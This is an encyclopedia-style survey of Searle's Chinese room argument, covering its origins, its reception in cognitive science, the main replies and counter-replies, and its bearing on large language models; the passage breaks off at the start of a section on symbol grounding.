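# The Chinese room argument: its reception and legacy in philosophy and cognitive science

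## The argument and how it became so widely discussed

The Chinese room argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that running the right computer program is not enough to give a machine a mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980, when some researchers in artificial intelligence had begun to claim that their programs understood English. It rests on an imagined case in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about the case ever since. The philosopher David Cole, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, calls it probably the most widely discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science since the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed that test in 1950, counting a machine as intelligent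 if its written conversation could pass for a person's.

### The room and its target

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just "meaningless squiggles". People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more rules for which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes. He can follow the rules because they identify the symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English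 stories, and to people outside these answers look just as good as the Chinese ones. Yet he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

The scripts and stories in Searle's thought experiment come from the research he was attacking. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though this isn't in the story, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs stored such knowledge in what he called a script and printed the answer a person would give. According to Searle, supporters of this work claimed that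 the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. He denied both claims. He chose Schank's programs because he knew them best, but thought the same reasoning applied to any other program, including Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA and Terry Winograd's language program SHRDLU.

Searle used the name Strong AI for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and literally understands. He had no objection to Weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds, much as they are for studying the weather. People came to dispute whether anybody held Strong AI in quite his sense. Searle could point to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who on his reading had claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that people have. But the psychologist Stevan Harnad (2001), in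 *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, complained that Searle had targeted a position nobody was quite ready to say they held, when a slightly different wording would have described what many researchers did believe.

Ten years later Searle restated the argument in steps. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, uses "syntax" for the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean. The steps are these:

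1. Programs are purely syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols by their form, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have semantics. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

If running a program were enough for having a mind, then by the second premise it would be enough for having meanings. But by the first premise a program has only syntax, and by the third syntax is not enough for meaning. The room has a smaller role in this version than it had in 1980. It serves only to support the third premise, which Searle also describes as true by definition "at one level". Critics of the 1980 paper had to address the man in the room, but critics of the later version could attack a premise instead. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument*,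 wondered whether Searle was clarifying his case with such restatements or giving his opponents a moving target, and leaned towards the latter.

Searle argued that nothing thinks merely because it runs a program, and that an artificial thinker would need causal powers at least equal to those by which brains produce minds. This conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine and people as machines that think. He also left open whether only living tissue can think, a question he called "up for grabs".

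### Why it mattered to cognitive science

Cognitive science in 1980 relied heavily on functionalism, the philosophical doctrine that a mental state is defined by its causal role (what causes it and what it causes) and that its material does not matter. Cole gives the example of a doorstop, which is defined by what it does and can be made of anything solid enough. Computationalism is the version of functionalism in which the relevant roles are computational, so being in a mental state means running the right program. Searle (1984) introduced the argument to British radio listeners in his Reith Lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, where he described the comparison of brains with digital computers as the prevailing view in philosophy, psychology and AI, and his own view as very much a minority one.

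Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, lists the reasons researchers had for comparing the mind to a computer program. Programs were already playing chess and answering questions, and it seemed that more of the same would eventually capture the whole mind. Mathematicians had shown that computation is so general that a computer can simulate just about anything. And the distinction between software and hardware appeared to settle the old puzzle of how a mind relates to a body: the mind was the software, and one program can run on physically very different machines.

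Searle used one of computationalism's attractions, the claim that physical details make no difference, against it. If the claim is true, a person working through the program by hand implements it as well as any computer, and should understand whatever the computer understands. Ordinarily nobody can check whether a machine has a mind, but the man running this program can report that he understands no Chinese. A computationalist therefore had to explain why his report did not count, find the understanding somewhere other than in him, or give up the doctrine. The answer made very little difference to the field's daily practice, since Searle did not challenge Weak AI and laboratories could go on writing the same programs. His argument cast doubt on the claim that a program that matched human answers was itself an explanation of human understanding.

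Earlier writers had anticipated much of the argument, and Cole traces several examples. Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine as if through a mill and finding only parts that push one another. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. In a 1961 Soviet short story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence. In 1978 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern of neurons firing in a brain, and asked whether the nation as a whole could be in pain. Searle's Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI's assumptions since 1965.

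Searle's version drew much more criticism, probably partly because anyone can imagine following rules for handling symbols they cannot read, which is easier than imagining being a nation. Much of the rest of the difference is due to where he published it.

### From a journal to the newsstand

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* publishes a long "target article" together with short commentaries from many disciplines and the author's response. Harnad was its editor. In 1979 his associate editor, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, told him he had secured a paper from Searle. Harnad read it quickly and was unimpressed, seeing it as "yet another tedious 'Granny Objection'" to the idea that people are computers. He agreed with Searle that a program on its own could not understand anything, but he also agreed with the chief objection, that a running program might still be part of a system that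 does understand.

Searle's manuscript already included that objection, the systems reply. He had tried the example out on audiences at several universities, and in the article he answered the most common responses, labelling each with the place where he had heard it (the systems reply is marked "Berkeley"). Readers therefore had a set of named objections and Searle's rebuttals to argue over from the start.

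The referees approved, the paper got a new title, and the journal sent it to about a hundred potential commentators. Harnad and Cole both count twenty-seven commentaries published with it, though Searle later gave the number as twenty-six. According to the journal's record, the article takes up eight pages of the September 1980 issue. The commentaries and Searle's response took up another thirty-three, and more of both followed in later issues. To Harnad's surprise, the article became the most influential target article the journal had published, and it still was when he wrote about it two decades later. It ranks forty-second in *The one hundred most influential works in cognitive science*, a list from the University of Minnesota's Center for Cognitive Sciences. Schank's book on scripts, the work that provoked it, ranks seventy-eighth.

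In 1984, Searle brought the argument to an audience beyond academic journals with his book *Minds, Brains and Science* and his Reith Lectures, which the BBC broadcast late that year. Harnad recalls that it had been a prime topic since the early 1980s in comp.ai, a group on Usenet, the early network of online discussion groups. He had to stay impartial in his own journal, so he went online in the middle to late 1980s to settle the debate there. In a surviving post, he offers his critique to anyone interested "on the off chance" that somebody had an objection he had not yet rebutted. He found the group full of arguments against Searle that he thought were bad, and he spent his time rebutting them while Searle wrote privately to encourage him. Some critics were angry enough to accuse Searle of having choked off funding for AI. Harnad reports the accusation but gives no evidence that it was true.

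In January 1990 *Scientific American* put the dispute before a general scientific readership. Searle's article ran first, followed in the same issue by "Could a Machine Think?" by Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), philosophers who work closely with neuroscience. Searle had evidently seen their piece, since his own replies to it. John McCarthy (1989), the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, also responded. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, he conceded that it might be better for someone like him to stay out of a debate among philosophers, but said he was joining in because Searle had "inadvertently" written something that could be tested. *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, a note from the software company Lucid signed Nick Bourbaki, was meant to sum up the quarrel, and mentions that some AI researchers had accused Searle of sins "ranging from mysticism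 to bigotry". Searle also wrote a new target article for Harnad's journal to mark the tenth anniversary, and soon afterwards had a published exchange with the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

The psychologist Steven Pinker noted that well over a hundred articles on the thought experiment had appeared by the mid-1990s. He gave its constant presence online as a reason for leaving every internet discussion list he was on. According to Anthony Freeman's review in Times Higher Education's *Output* (2003), Searle could count more than a hundred published attacks by 1997, to which his most persistent opponent, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, retorted, "but I guess he can't read them". Later measures are rougher. Cole reports that a Google Scholar search for the argument's name returns thousands of results, some of them on theatre and psychotherapy, and that a British video game company took the name The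 Chinese Room in 2007. Searle said he was puzzled by the attention. He thought his point "rather obvious" and could only suppose that it had touched a nerve.

### Hayes's definition of cognitive science

Many accounts of the argument's fame repeat a joke attributed to the computer scientist Patrick Hayes, that cognitive science is the attempt to refute Searle. Harnad gives the fullest version, in which Hayes, at a conference on cognitive curricula in Rochester, defined the field as "the ongoing research program of showing Searle's Chinese Room Argument to be false". Harnad writes that he believes Hayes added "and silly" at the time.

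Harnad was well placed to know. Hayes co-edited the proceedings, dated 1982, and the entry for Harnad (1982), in *Discussion (passim)*, lists Harnad among those who spoke. But he was writing some twenty years later. An earlier draft of his has the same wording and the same hedge. Cole dates the definition only to "by 1991", as he did in the 2008 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Hayes could still have given it at Rochester, though a reader would naturally assume it dates from about 1991. Damper, citing Harnad, drops the hedge, has Hayes calling the argument "false—and silly", and then treats the phrase as Hayes's settled opinion.

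Hayes set out his views under his own name in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), a debate by electronic mail printed in the journal *Minds and Machines*. The definition does not appear there, but he does hold that the argument fails. He compares himself to someone who has glimpsed a new kind of creature and hears from a blind man that no such thing can exist. He objects that a man consciously following rules is only simulating a computer, so the program is not running in the room at all. Yet he grants that "it is not easy to state my position clearly", and at one point tells Harnad that the two of them have only "held our intuitions up against one another". It is therefore safe to attribute "false" to Hayes, but "silly" depends on one man's uncertain memory of a conference, and it fits poorly with the effort Hayes put into the debate ten years later.

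### A book for the twenty-first anniversary

*Views into the Chinese Room* (Preston and Bishop, 2002) marked the argument's twenty-first anniversary with nineteen essays and a long introduction by John Preston, one of the editors. Searle's retrospective, "Twenty-One Years in the Chinese Room", opens the collection. The other contributors include philosophers such as Block and John Haugeland, the mathematician Roger Penrose, the early AI researcher Herbert Simon, the robotics researcher Kevin Warwick, and Alison Adam, who writes on cyborgs and the boundary between people and machines. Harnad's recollections of 1979 come from his chapter in the book.

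Freeman pointed out that the subtitle's description, "new essays", was true only in a loose sense. Block's and Penrose's chapters reuse published material, and Winograd's is a light revision of a commentary that he wrote in 1979 for the original journal issue but that missed the deadline. Freeman observed that most of the contributors were critical of Searle, who did not answer any of them directly. He still thought the collection was excellent, and he admired Harnad's chapter most. He regretted Dennett's absence and guessed that Dennett had declined because he believed he had already demolished the argument.

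The volume covers neuroscience, sociology, physics and science studies as well as philosophy and computing. In *The Chinese carnival*, Mark Sprevak (2005) found "something like a carnival atmosphere" around the argument, which had also reached newspapers and television. He found the mixture enjoyable to read but thought the argument risked ending up in an interdisciplinary no man's land. The computer scientist William Rapaport spent most of his review disputing the chapters one by one, including Searle's, but still recommended the book as a good place to explore the issues the argument raises.

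Rapaport closed by quoting Preston, who wrote that after two decades of refutations there was "(still) little agreement about exactly how the argument goes wrong", or about how computational cognitive scientists should reply. Damper found the same among AI researchers, who generally agreed that Searle was mistaken but disagreed about where the mistake was.

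## The view that the argument fails

Most people who have written about the Chinese room think Searle was wrong. Harnad, who accepts much of the argument, estimated after two decades of debate that "the overwhelming majority" of commentators rejected it, including many who agreed that computers can't understand anything. Some of their objections concede much more to Searle than others.

### From the man to the system

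The most common objection is the systems reply. Its supporters grant that the man understands no Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the stock of symbols and the paper he uses for intermediate steps. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out the instructions, which nobody expects to understand anything by itself. Cole counts Block, Dennett, Fodor, the philosopher John Haugeland and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the other supporters.

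Searle thought it ridiculous that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does. According to Larry Hauser's *Chinese Room Argument* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle also objected that the reply would put minds everywhere, since at some level of description even his stomach processes information. His main answer was to change the example so that the man memorises the rule book and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, Searle argues, and since he still doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

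Several critics replied that a system inside Searle's head need not be Searle. Cole and Block think the result would resemble multiple personality, with an English speaker who knows no Chinese and a Chinese speaker who knows no English sharing one head. Cole argues that if the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or what the speaker had for breakfast, the answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast, because they come from the program and its database rather than from his own memories and opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, as a speaker who has different memories and denies knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it.

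Philosophers call this version the virtual mind reply. They compare the supposed Chinese speaker to a video game character, which has traits that the console lacks. The reply leaves open whether such a speaker exists. Penrose found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's rule-following without affecting that person's consciousness. Harnad dismissed such proposals as ad hoc.

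In his essay for *Views into the Chinese Room*, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives a version of the objection that he calls the logical reply. He insists that it takes no side on whether the room understands Chinese. Searle argues that because the man's symbol handling does not enable the man to understand Chinese, it does not enable the room as a whole to understand Chinese. Copeland applies the same form of inference to a different subject. Suppose the man, whom he calls Clerk, has no taxable assets in Japan. The organisation Clerk works for might still have some, such as an office building in Tokyo. Searle's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premise alone.

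Damper thinks the company analogy is weak because company law creates organisations so that they can own things and act on people's behalf, and nothing similar is true of a man in a room with a rule book. He adds that the logical reply is hardly new, since the systems reply already covers it if it says only that the whole system *could* understand. He has a point about novelty, but his complaint about the analogy matters less than he thinks, because a counterexample shows that a form of inference is invalid however little the counterexample resembles the original case.

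Searle could reply that he was relying on more than the argument's form. In 1990 he wrote that shuffling symbols gives no access to their meanings, and that this holds for the whole room as much as for the person inside. The conclusion does follow if this claim is added, but the claim is close to the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, which the story of the room was supposed to support. Searle's conclusion could therefore still be true despite Copeland's example, but the example makes it hard to use the man's ignorance as evidence for it.

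The memorised version needs a different principle, which Copeland states as "if you can't do *X*, then no part of you can do *X*". In his counterexample, fanatical AI researchers take over part of a man's brain and use it, without his knowledge, to solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics he can't do himself. Damper found the story wildly implausible. Copeland also gives a more ordinary example, in which unconscious parts of our brains solve such equations whenever we catch a cricket ball.

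Haugeland calls this kind of mistake the part-whole fallacy, and thinks Searle commits it by asking what it would be like to be the central processing unit of a mind. If Searle memorises the program, the question becomes what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that make up another mind. Haugeland sees no reason why the person carrying them out should share that mind's understanding.

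### What a running program is

Other critics attack the premise that programs are purely syntactic. They accept it for a program written on paper, but not for one that is running. Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add two numbers, and that AI's claims are about running programs. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody: a recipe is only syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. According to Cole, a running computer is a complicated electrical device whose states cause one another, and the ones and zeros are our way of describing those states.

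According to Haugeland, no serious AI researcher ever believed that syntax alone was enough for a mind. For something to be a program at all, he argues, people must be able to describe it syntactically, interpret it as meaning something, and build it as a physical system with the right causal powers. Haugeland adapts the phrase "the right causal powers" from Searle, who had said nearly the same about brains, and describes AI as a proposal about what kind of causal powers a mind requires. If he is right, Searle's version of Strong AI is a straw man.

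Searle had already answered this line of thought with a dilemma. If his critics mean symbols in the abstract, these have no physical powers beyond bringing about the program's next step. If they mean the hardware, it does have physical powers (his own computers gave off heat and hummed), but Strong AI says that the hardware doesn't matter. The symbols also don't determine their own meaning. The man in the room might treat them as chess moves, and somebody at the window might read them as stock-market predictions. But the dilemma omits the option that Dennett and Chalmers defend. On their view, a program organises how a machine's states depend on one another. Many materials could share that organisation, and a page of code doesn't have it. Searle's chess example is harder for them to answer, because it is not obvious that organisation alone makes a state be about hamburgers rather than bishops.

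A related dispute concerns simulation. Searle says that nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion, and that simulated thinking is no more real. Copeland replied that some simulations do duplicate what they simulate. Damper's example is the electronic system that replaced mechanical engine controls in cars, which simulates the old mechanism internally and actually adjusts the fuel mixture. Rapaport adds that a photocopy of a book contains the same information as the book because information depends on structure, and he thinks cognition does too. Searle's analogy supports his conclusion only if thinking is more like digestion than like engine control or information, which the two sides dispute.

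Rey objects that Searle attacks the wrong theory. The rule book works like a phrasebook, pairing incoming sentences with suitable replies, and Rey agrees that a system could pass the Turing test this way without understanding anything. But functionalists care how a system produces its answers. Rey's own version of functionalism requires internal representations that can be true or false, along with separate programs for perceiving, reasoning and making decisions. The rules for Chinese would have to connect the characters to all of these. Rey sketches a "modest mind" of this kind, and argues that to explain its behaviour we would have to attribute to it the same beliefs and desires that we attribute to a Chinese speaker.

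Rey's proposal overlaps with the robot reply, on which symbols gain meaning when sensors and limbs connect the program to the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, eaten or heard about one, and a robot with cameras and arms might learn in a similar way. Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and still only matches shapes. He also argued that anyone who demands causal connections with the outside world has conceded that thinking is more than symbol manipulation.

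In his 1980 commentary, Fodor agreed that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs, but held that a robot with the right causal links to the world might have them. He argued that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link, and that one bad link doesn't show that every link would fail. The philosopher Tim Crane thought that if Searle memorised the rules and went out to act among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. Both replies defend the possibility of an artificial mind but give up the claim that Searle set out to refute, so they are weaker evidence that his argument fails than supporters of the robot reply sometimes suggest.

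### From rule books to networks

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They object that he cannot simply assume his third premise, that syntax is not enough for semantics, because the research he is attacking was meant to find out whether it is. They illustrate the problem with a parallel argument that wrongly rejects the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light is an electromagnetic wave. In this argument, electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves are not enough for luminance, so electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. A man waving a magnet in a dark room seems to prove it, since the room stays dark. But the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, at a frequency about 10<sup>15</sup> times too low to be visible.

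Searle replied that the two cases differ. Physicists could investigate what electromagnetic waves cause, but formal symbols have no hidden physical properties. He called the third premise a logical truth. This answer works only if the Churchlands were talking about symbols in the abstract, so the dispute again depends on what a running program is.

The Churchlands had their own reasons for doubting that classical AI would produce a thinking machine. A conventional program applies rules to symbols one step at a time, while a brain handles signals along millions of pathways at once. The retina alone sends almost a million signals simultaneously. The Churchlands put their hopes in artificial neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass activity to one another along connections of different strengths. The network's response to an input depends on those strengths, and no unit applies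 a rule about restaurants or Chinese.

Searle answered with the "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and who do by hand what the units and connections of a parallel network do. Together they give correct Chinese answers, but none of them knows any Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the whole group to learn what any word means. He also pointed out that one machine working step by step can compute anything a parallel network can, so one man could do the work of the entire gym. Copeland thought the inference from part to whole was even more obviously flawed here than in the original room, since each man does only a tiny share of the work. Searle allowed that a big enough gym might develop mental features, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation.

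His point about equivalence is mathematically correct, but whether it settles anything about minds depends on what two systems must share for both to have minds. Rapaport distinguishes systems that only give the same outputs for the same inputs from systems that also share their algorithms and data structures. The philosopher Andy Clark, who agreed with Searle about Schank's programs, argued that the details that matter for thought are in the fine-grained structure of the network. But a man in a room could reproduce those details too, given enough time, so Clark's objection would again depend on the systems reply.

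Large language models have made this part of the dispute less hypothetical. Schank's group wrote its scripts by hand, whereas a language model acquires its abilities when a very large network's connections are adjusted to predict text. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of human-readable rules could capture everything such a model does. A complete set would amount to an expert system, an older kind of program built from explicit rules, and expert systems have always been weaker than language models. The paper is about explanation and safety, and its evidence is the historical record of expert systems rather than a new experiment. If Cheng is right, Searle's rule book is a poor picture of how these models work. A person could still run one, though, because Searle's man needs only to be able to follow the instructions,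 which would be to multiply numbers together and add the results, many billions of times.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues directly against Searle, using addition as its example. A questioner can ask the room in Chinese to add any two numbers, and no finite book can list every answer, so the book must contain a general method, such as rules for carrying digits. The paper concludes that the rule book itself must hold the knowledge, and presents this as more precise than the systems reply, which doesn't specify where in the system the understanding is. The reasoning is mathematical and doesn't depend on findings about trained models. It works well against anyone who imagines the room as a giant list of answers, but Searle described a program from the start, and he would say that a man can carry digits by manipulating symbols he doesn't understand.

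The findings that bear most closely on Searle's third premise concern the internal states that language models develop during training. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites strong evidence that these states encode the meaning of a text as well as its grammar. It also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that Llama-2 models represent places and times in an orderly way that a simple linear calculation can read off. A system trained only to predict words had thus learned to track something about the world the words describe. This fits Rapaport's older proposal that enough relations among symbols can amount to semantics. But the same paper warns that such structure does not settle whether a model understands, and that a match between internal states and the world doesn't prove that the model represents the world, which is close to Searle's point about the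 chess moves.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, compared the models' internal workings with Gottlob Frege's and Bertrand Russell's theories of meaning, and also reached a "more nuanced picture" rather than a verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether the models understand, and presents Searle's room as the classic argument for doubt. The new findings make it harder to treat his third premise as obvious, but they haven't refuted it.

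### Two meanings of Strong AI

Hauser's objection would hold even if Searle were right in every dispute so far. Hauser argues that Searle uses "Strong AI" both for the claim that computers do or could think and for the claim that thought is nothing but computation. Searle offers a choice between Strong AI, on which the machine thinks, and Weak AI, on which it only simulates thinking. He then rejects Strong AI and concludes that the machine only simulates thinking. But the Chinese room refutes at most the claim that thought is nothing but computation. A computer might still think, because it might have whatever else thinking requires. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, therefore calls the argument "logically and scientifically a dud" when people use it against AI in general.

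Searle's own words partly support Hauser's distinction. In 1990 Searle wrote that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". He defined Strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, because thinking is nothing more than running such a program. But in 1980 he had also concluded that Schank's computer did not understand its stories even partially. That conclusion requires the further claim that the computer had nothing relevant that the man in the room lacked. This may well be true of Schank's machine, but the argument about programs does not establish it.

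Hauser goes further and says that computers' behaviour is good evidence that they do think, so if thought needs something besides computation, computers probably have that too. Few people who doubt machine understanding will accept this, since they doubt that the behaviour is good evidence. But Hauser doesn't need this claim for his narrower point that refuting a theory of thought doesn't show that any particular machine lacks thought.

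Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in their contribution to the 2002 collection. They gave up the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand, but defended the claim that people can write programs that meet ordinary tests of understanding, citing three existing programs as evidence. Rapaport was underwhelmed because each program covered only part of what understanding a language involves, though he counted the work as progress.

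### Contempt for the argument

Some critics thought the argument was worse than mistaken. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, called Searle's article a "religious diatribe against AI, masquerading as a serious scientific argument". Dennett's commentary in the same issue called it "sophistry", as he recalled in a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books. More recently, *Agentic Large Language Models* criticizes the choice of Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as a tendentious example of unintelligible writing.

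Dennett made the most sweeping dismissal in a letter to The New York Review of Books after Searle reviewed his book there in November 1995. He wrote that the Chinese room was popular with non-experts, although "just about everyone who knows anything about the field dismissed it long ago". He counted seven published criticisms of his own and said that one, from 1987, had shown all three of Searle's premises to be false on the readings the argument needs. Searle replied that he had answered critics dozens of times, and complained that Dennett's crushing argument was "always just offstage". He had reread the 1987 piece and thought Dennett had mistaken an argument about meaning for one about consciousness, and had assumed that whatever behaves as if it had a mind has one.

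Damper, who described himself as neutral, judged that Searle had not dealt with Dennett's main criticism in his reply, but had trouble saying what that criticism was. It might be that the man who memorises the program does understand Chinese, that a second person inside him does, or that no human being could perform such a feat. Dennett's remark is half right about expert opinion. Harnad also estimated that most commentators rejected the argument, but the publication of seven replies to it suggests that they had not dismissed it.

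The dates give little support to the accusation, which Harnad passed on, that Searle cut off AI's funding. Holloway's *The First AI Winter (1974–1980)* describes a steep fall in funding over those years and attributes it to researchers' unkept promises. Searle's paper came out in September 1980, when that fall was nearly over.

A second slump began around 1987, when the argument was well known, so the timing alone can't rule out some influence. But *AI winter*, an encyclopedia article on these slumps, attributes the collapse to inflated expectations and the disappointment that followed. It adds that two leading AI researchers, one of them Schank, whose programs Searle had attacked, had warned the business world in 1984 that this would happen.

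## The view that the argument succeeds, in whole or in part

People who accept the Chinese room argument disagree about what it proves. Searle thought it refuted Strong AI and gave researchers reason to study the brain. Harnad thinks it refutes one theory of the mind and leaves nearly everything else open. Others share Searle's conclusion but reach it mostly through their own arguments.

### Searle after twenty-one years

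In *Twenty-one years in the Chinese Room*, a reprint of his essay for the anniversary collection, Searle (2008) wrote that he had answered more criticisms of this argument than of all his other controversial theses combined, and that none had shaken it. He now rested it on what he called two logical truths, that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. He also allowed that a computer might have meaningful thoughts for some reason other than its program. Running a certain program on certain hardware might cause consciousness, for example, but he held that this would no longer be Strong AI.

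Rapaport objected that neither claim is a logical truth, because people can deny both without contradicting themselves. He thinks relations among symbols can amount to meaning, and if so, those symbols could include a program's internal representations of things in the world. Even if Rapaport is wrong about meaning, he could still be right that Searle needed to argue for the claim.

In the 1990s Searle made a more radical claim, that whether something is running a program depends on an observer. His original argument had taken for granted that computers run programs. In his later view, ones and zeros are not physical properties. People assign them to voltages, and Searle thought they could assign them to anything. He argued that the moving molecules in a wall must contain some pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. But a brain has its thoughts regardless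 of how anyone interprets it, so he concluded that no scientific theory could explain thought as computation. Cole quotes him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as saying that the point was obvious and that he should have seen it ten years earlier.

Block replied in the 2002 collection that a wall is not a computer, because a computer must satisfy counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened under different conditions. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 would have shown 9 if somebody had typed 4 and 5. One might match the molecules in a wall to the steps of a single calculation, but the wall would not have gone through the right steps for a different one. This refutes the wall example, though Searle can still make the weaker point that somebody has to decide which voltage counts as a one. That point does not undermine a theory based only on how a machine's states depend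 on one another.

Mark Bishop, one of the collection's editors, tried to get further with a similar idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Bishop argued that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through a series of states that matches what a given computer does with a given input. If this were enough for consciousness, nearly everything would be conscious. Bishop found this absurd and concluded that no computer is conscious merely because it computes. Rapaport answered that something can do one part of what a thinking machine does without thinking, which is close to Block's point about the wall. Bishop's version is somewhat harder to dismiss because it concerns experience, and it would be odd if what a machine feels now depended on what it would have done with an input it never received.

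Penrose accepted the Chinese room argument, and had long used Gödel's theorem to argue against computational theories of mind. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and infers that physical processes in the brain do something no computer can. This is a much stronger claim than Searle's, since Searle accepted that computers could simulate the brain. Rapaport objected that a computer could use two formal systems, one that fails to prove a statement and another that determines that it is true.

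Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel appealed to real robots, which they called "zombanimals" because the machines behave like animals but have no consciousness. They wrote that if Searle, in the room, took over everything such a robot uses to see, he would appear to see with understanding but clearly would not. Rapaport objected to "clearly", because the equipment needed to appear to see with understanding might be the same as the equipment needed to do it.

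### Harnad's restatement

Harnad began as an opponent of the argument. He published a critique, "Minds, Machines and Searle", in 1989 and heard nothing from Searle about it. After months of defending Searle online, he begged him to read the paper and see that they were adversaries. Searle replied that parts of the paper were open to reasonable disagreement, but that Harnad agreed with him on the essential point, which everybody else was disputing, and asked why he didn't just say so. Harnad realised that Searle was right. The point had seemed so obvious that he had skipped it to get to the parts he thought were wrong. His change of mind was smaller than his account suggests, since the 1989 paper, as Cole quotes it, already said that the argument "looks valid" and worked against the systems reply.

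Harnad thought Searle had stated his case badly, and he rebuilt it as an argument against computationalism. He starts by supposing that some program could keep up a written correspondence in Chinese for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a human pen-pal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Mental states are computational states. To understand Chinese is to run the right program.
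2. Computational states do not depend on what implements them. Something has to run the program, but the physical details make no difference.
3. Therefore, if one system understands Chinese because it runs this program, every system that runs it understands Chinese.
4. Searle could run the program himself, and he would not understand Chinese.
5. Therefore running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and computationalism is false.

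This version avoids several of the usual objections. It concerns running programs, so the objection that a program does nothing until it is run does not apply. It also does not need the disputed premise about syntax and semantics. Harnad adds that many replies concede Searle's point by abandoning the theory he attacks. Some critics do this by saying that no computer could pass the test, or that passing it wouldn't show understanding. Others do it by denying step 2, when they say that a computer is the right kind of thing to run the program and a man is the wrong kind.

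The weak point is step 4, where the systems reply still applies. Harnad rejects that reply but concedes that the argument "is not a proof", calling it the only plausible prediction from what we know. Rapaport also suggested that the argument's opponents could fall back on claiming that cognition is computable, rather than that it is computation. On that view, a program could reproduce what a brain does even if the brain works by some other means.

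Harnad's version also has a weaker conclusion than Searle wanted. If it works, cognition cannot be *all* computation, but it could still be partly computational. Searle can put himself in the computer's place only because, on the theory he is attacking, only the program matters. If understanding also needed cameras, limbs or some chemical process, a man following rules would no longer be the whole system, and his failure to understand would not show that the system fails too. For the same reason, Harnad thinks Searle was wrong to conclude that the Turing test is worthless or that researchers must turn to the brain. The weaker conclusion is easier to accept, and it probably explains how Harnad could hold that Searle and his critics were each right about something.

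### Symbol grounding and theories of content

Harnad opened his retrospective with the historian J. H. Hexter's remark that when a signpost to London points out to sea from the cliffs of Dover, ripping it up helps, even if nobody yet knows the right road. Harnad thought Searle had done that and had also given some idea of where to look.

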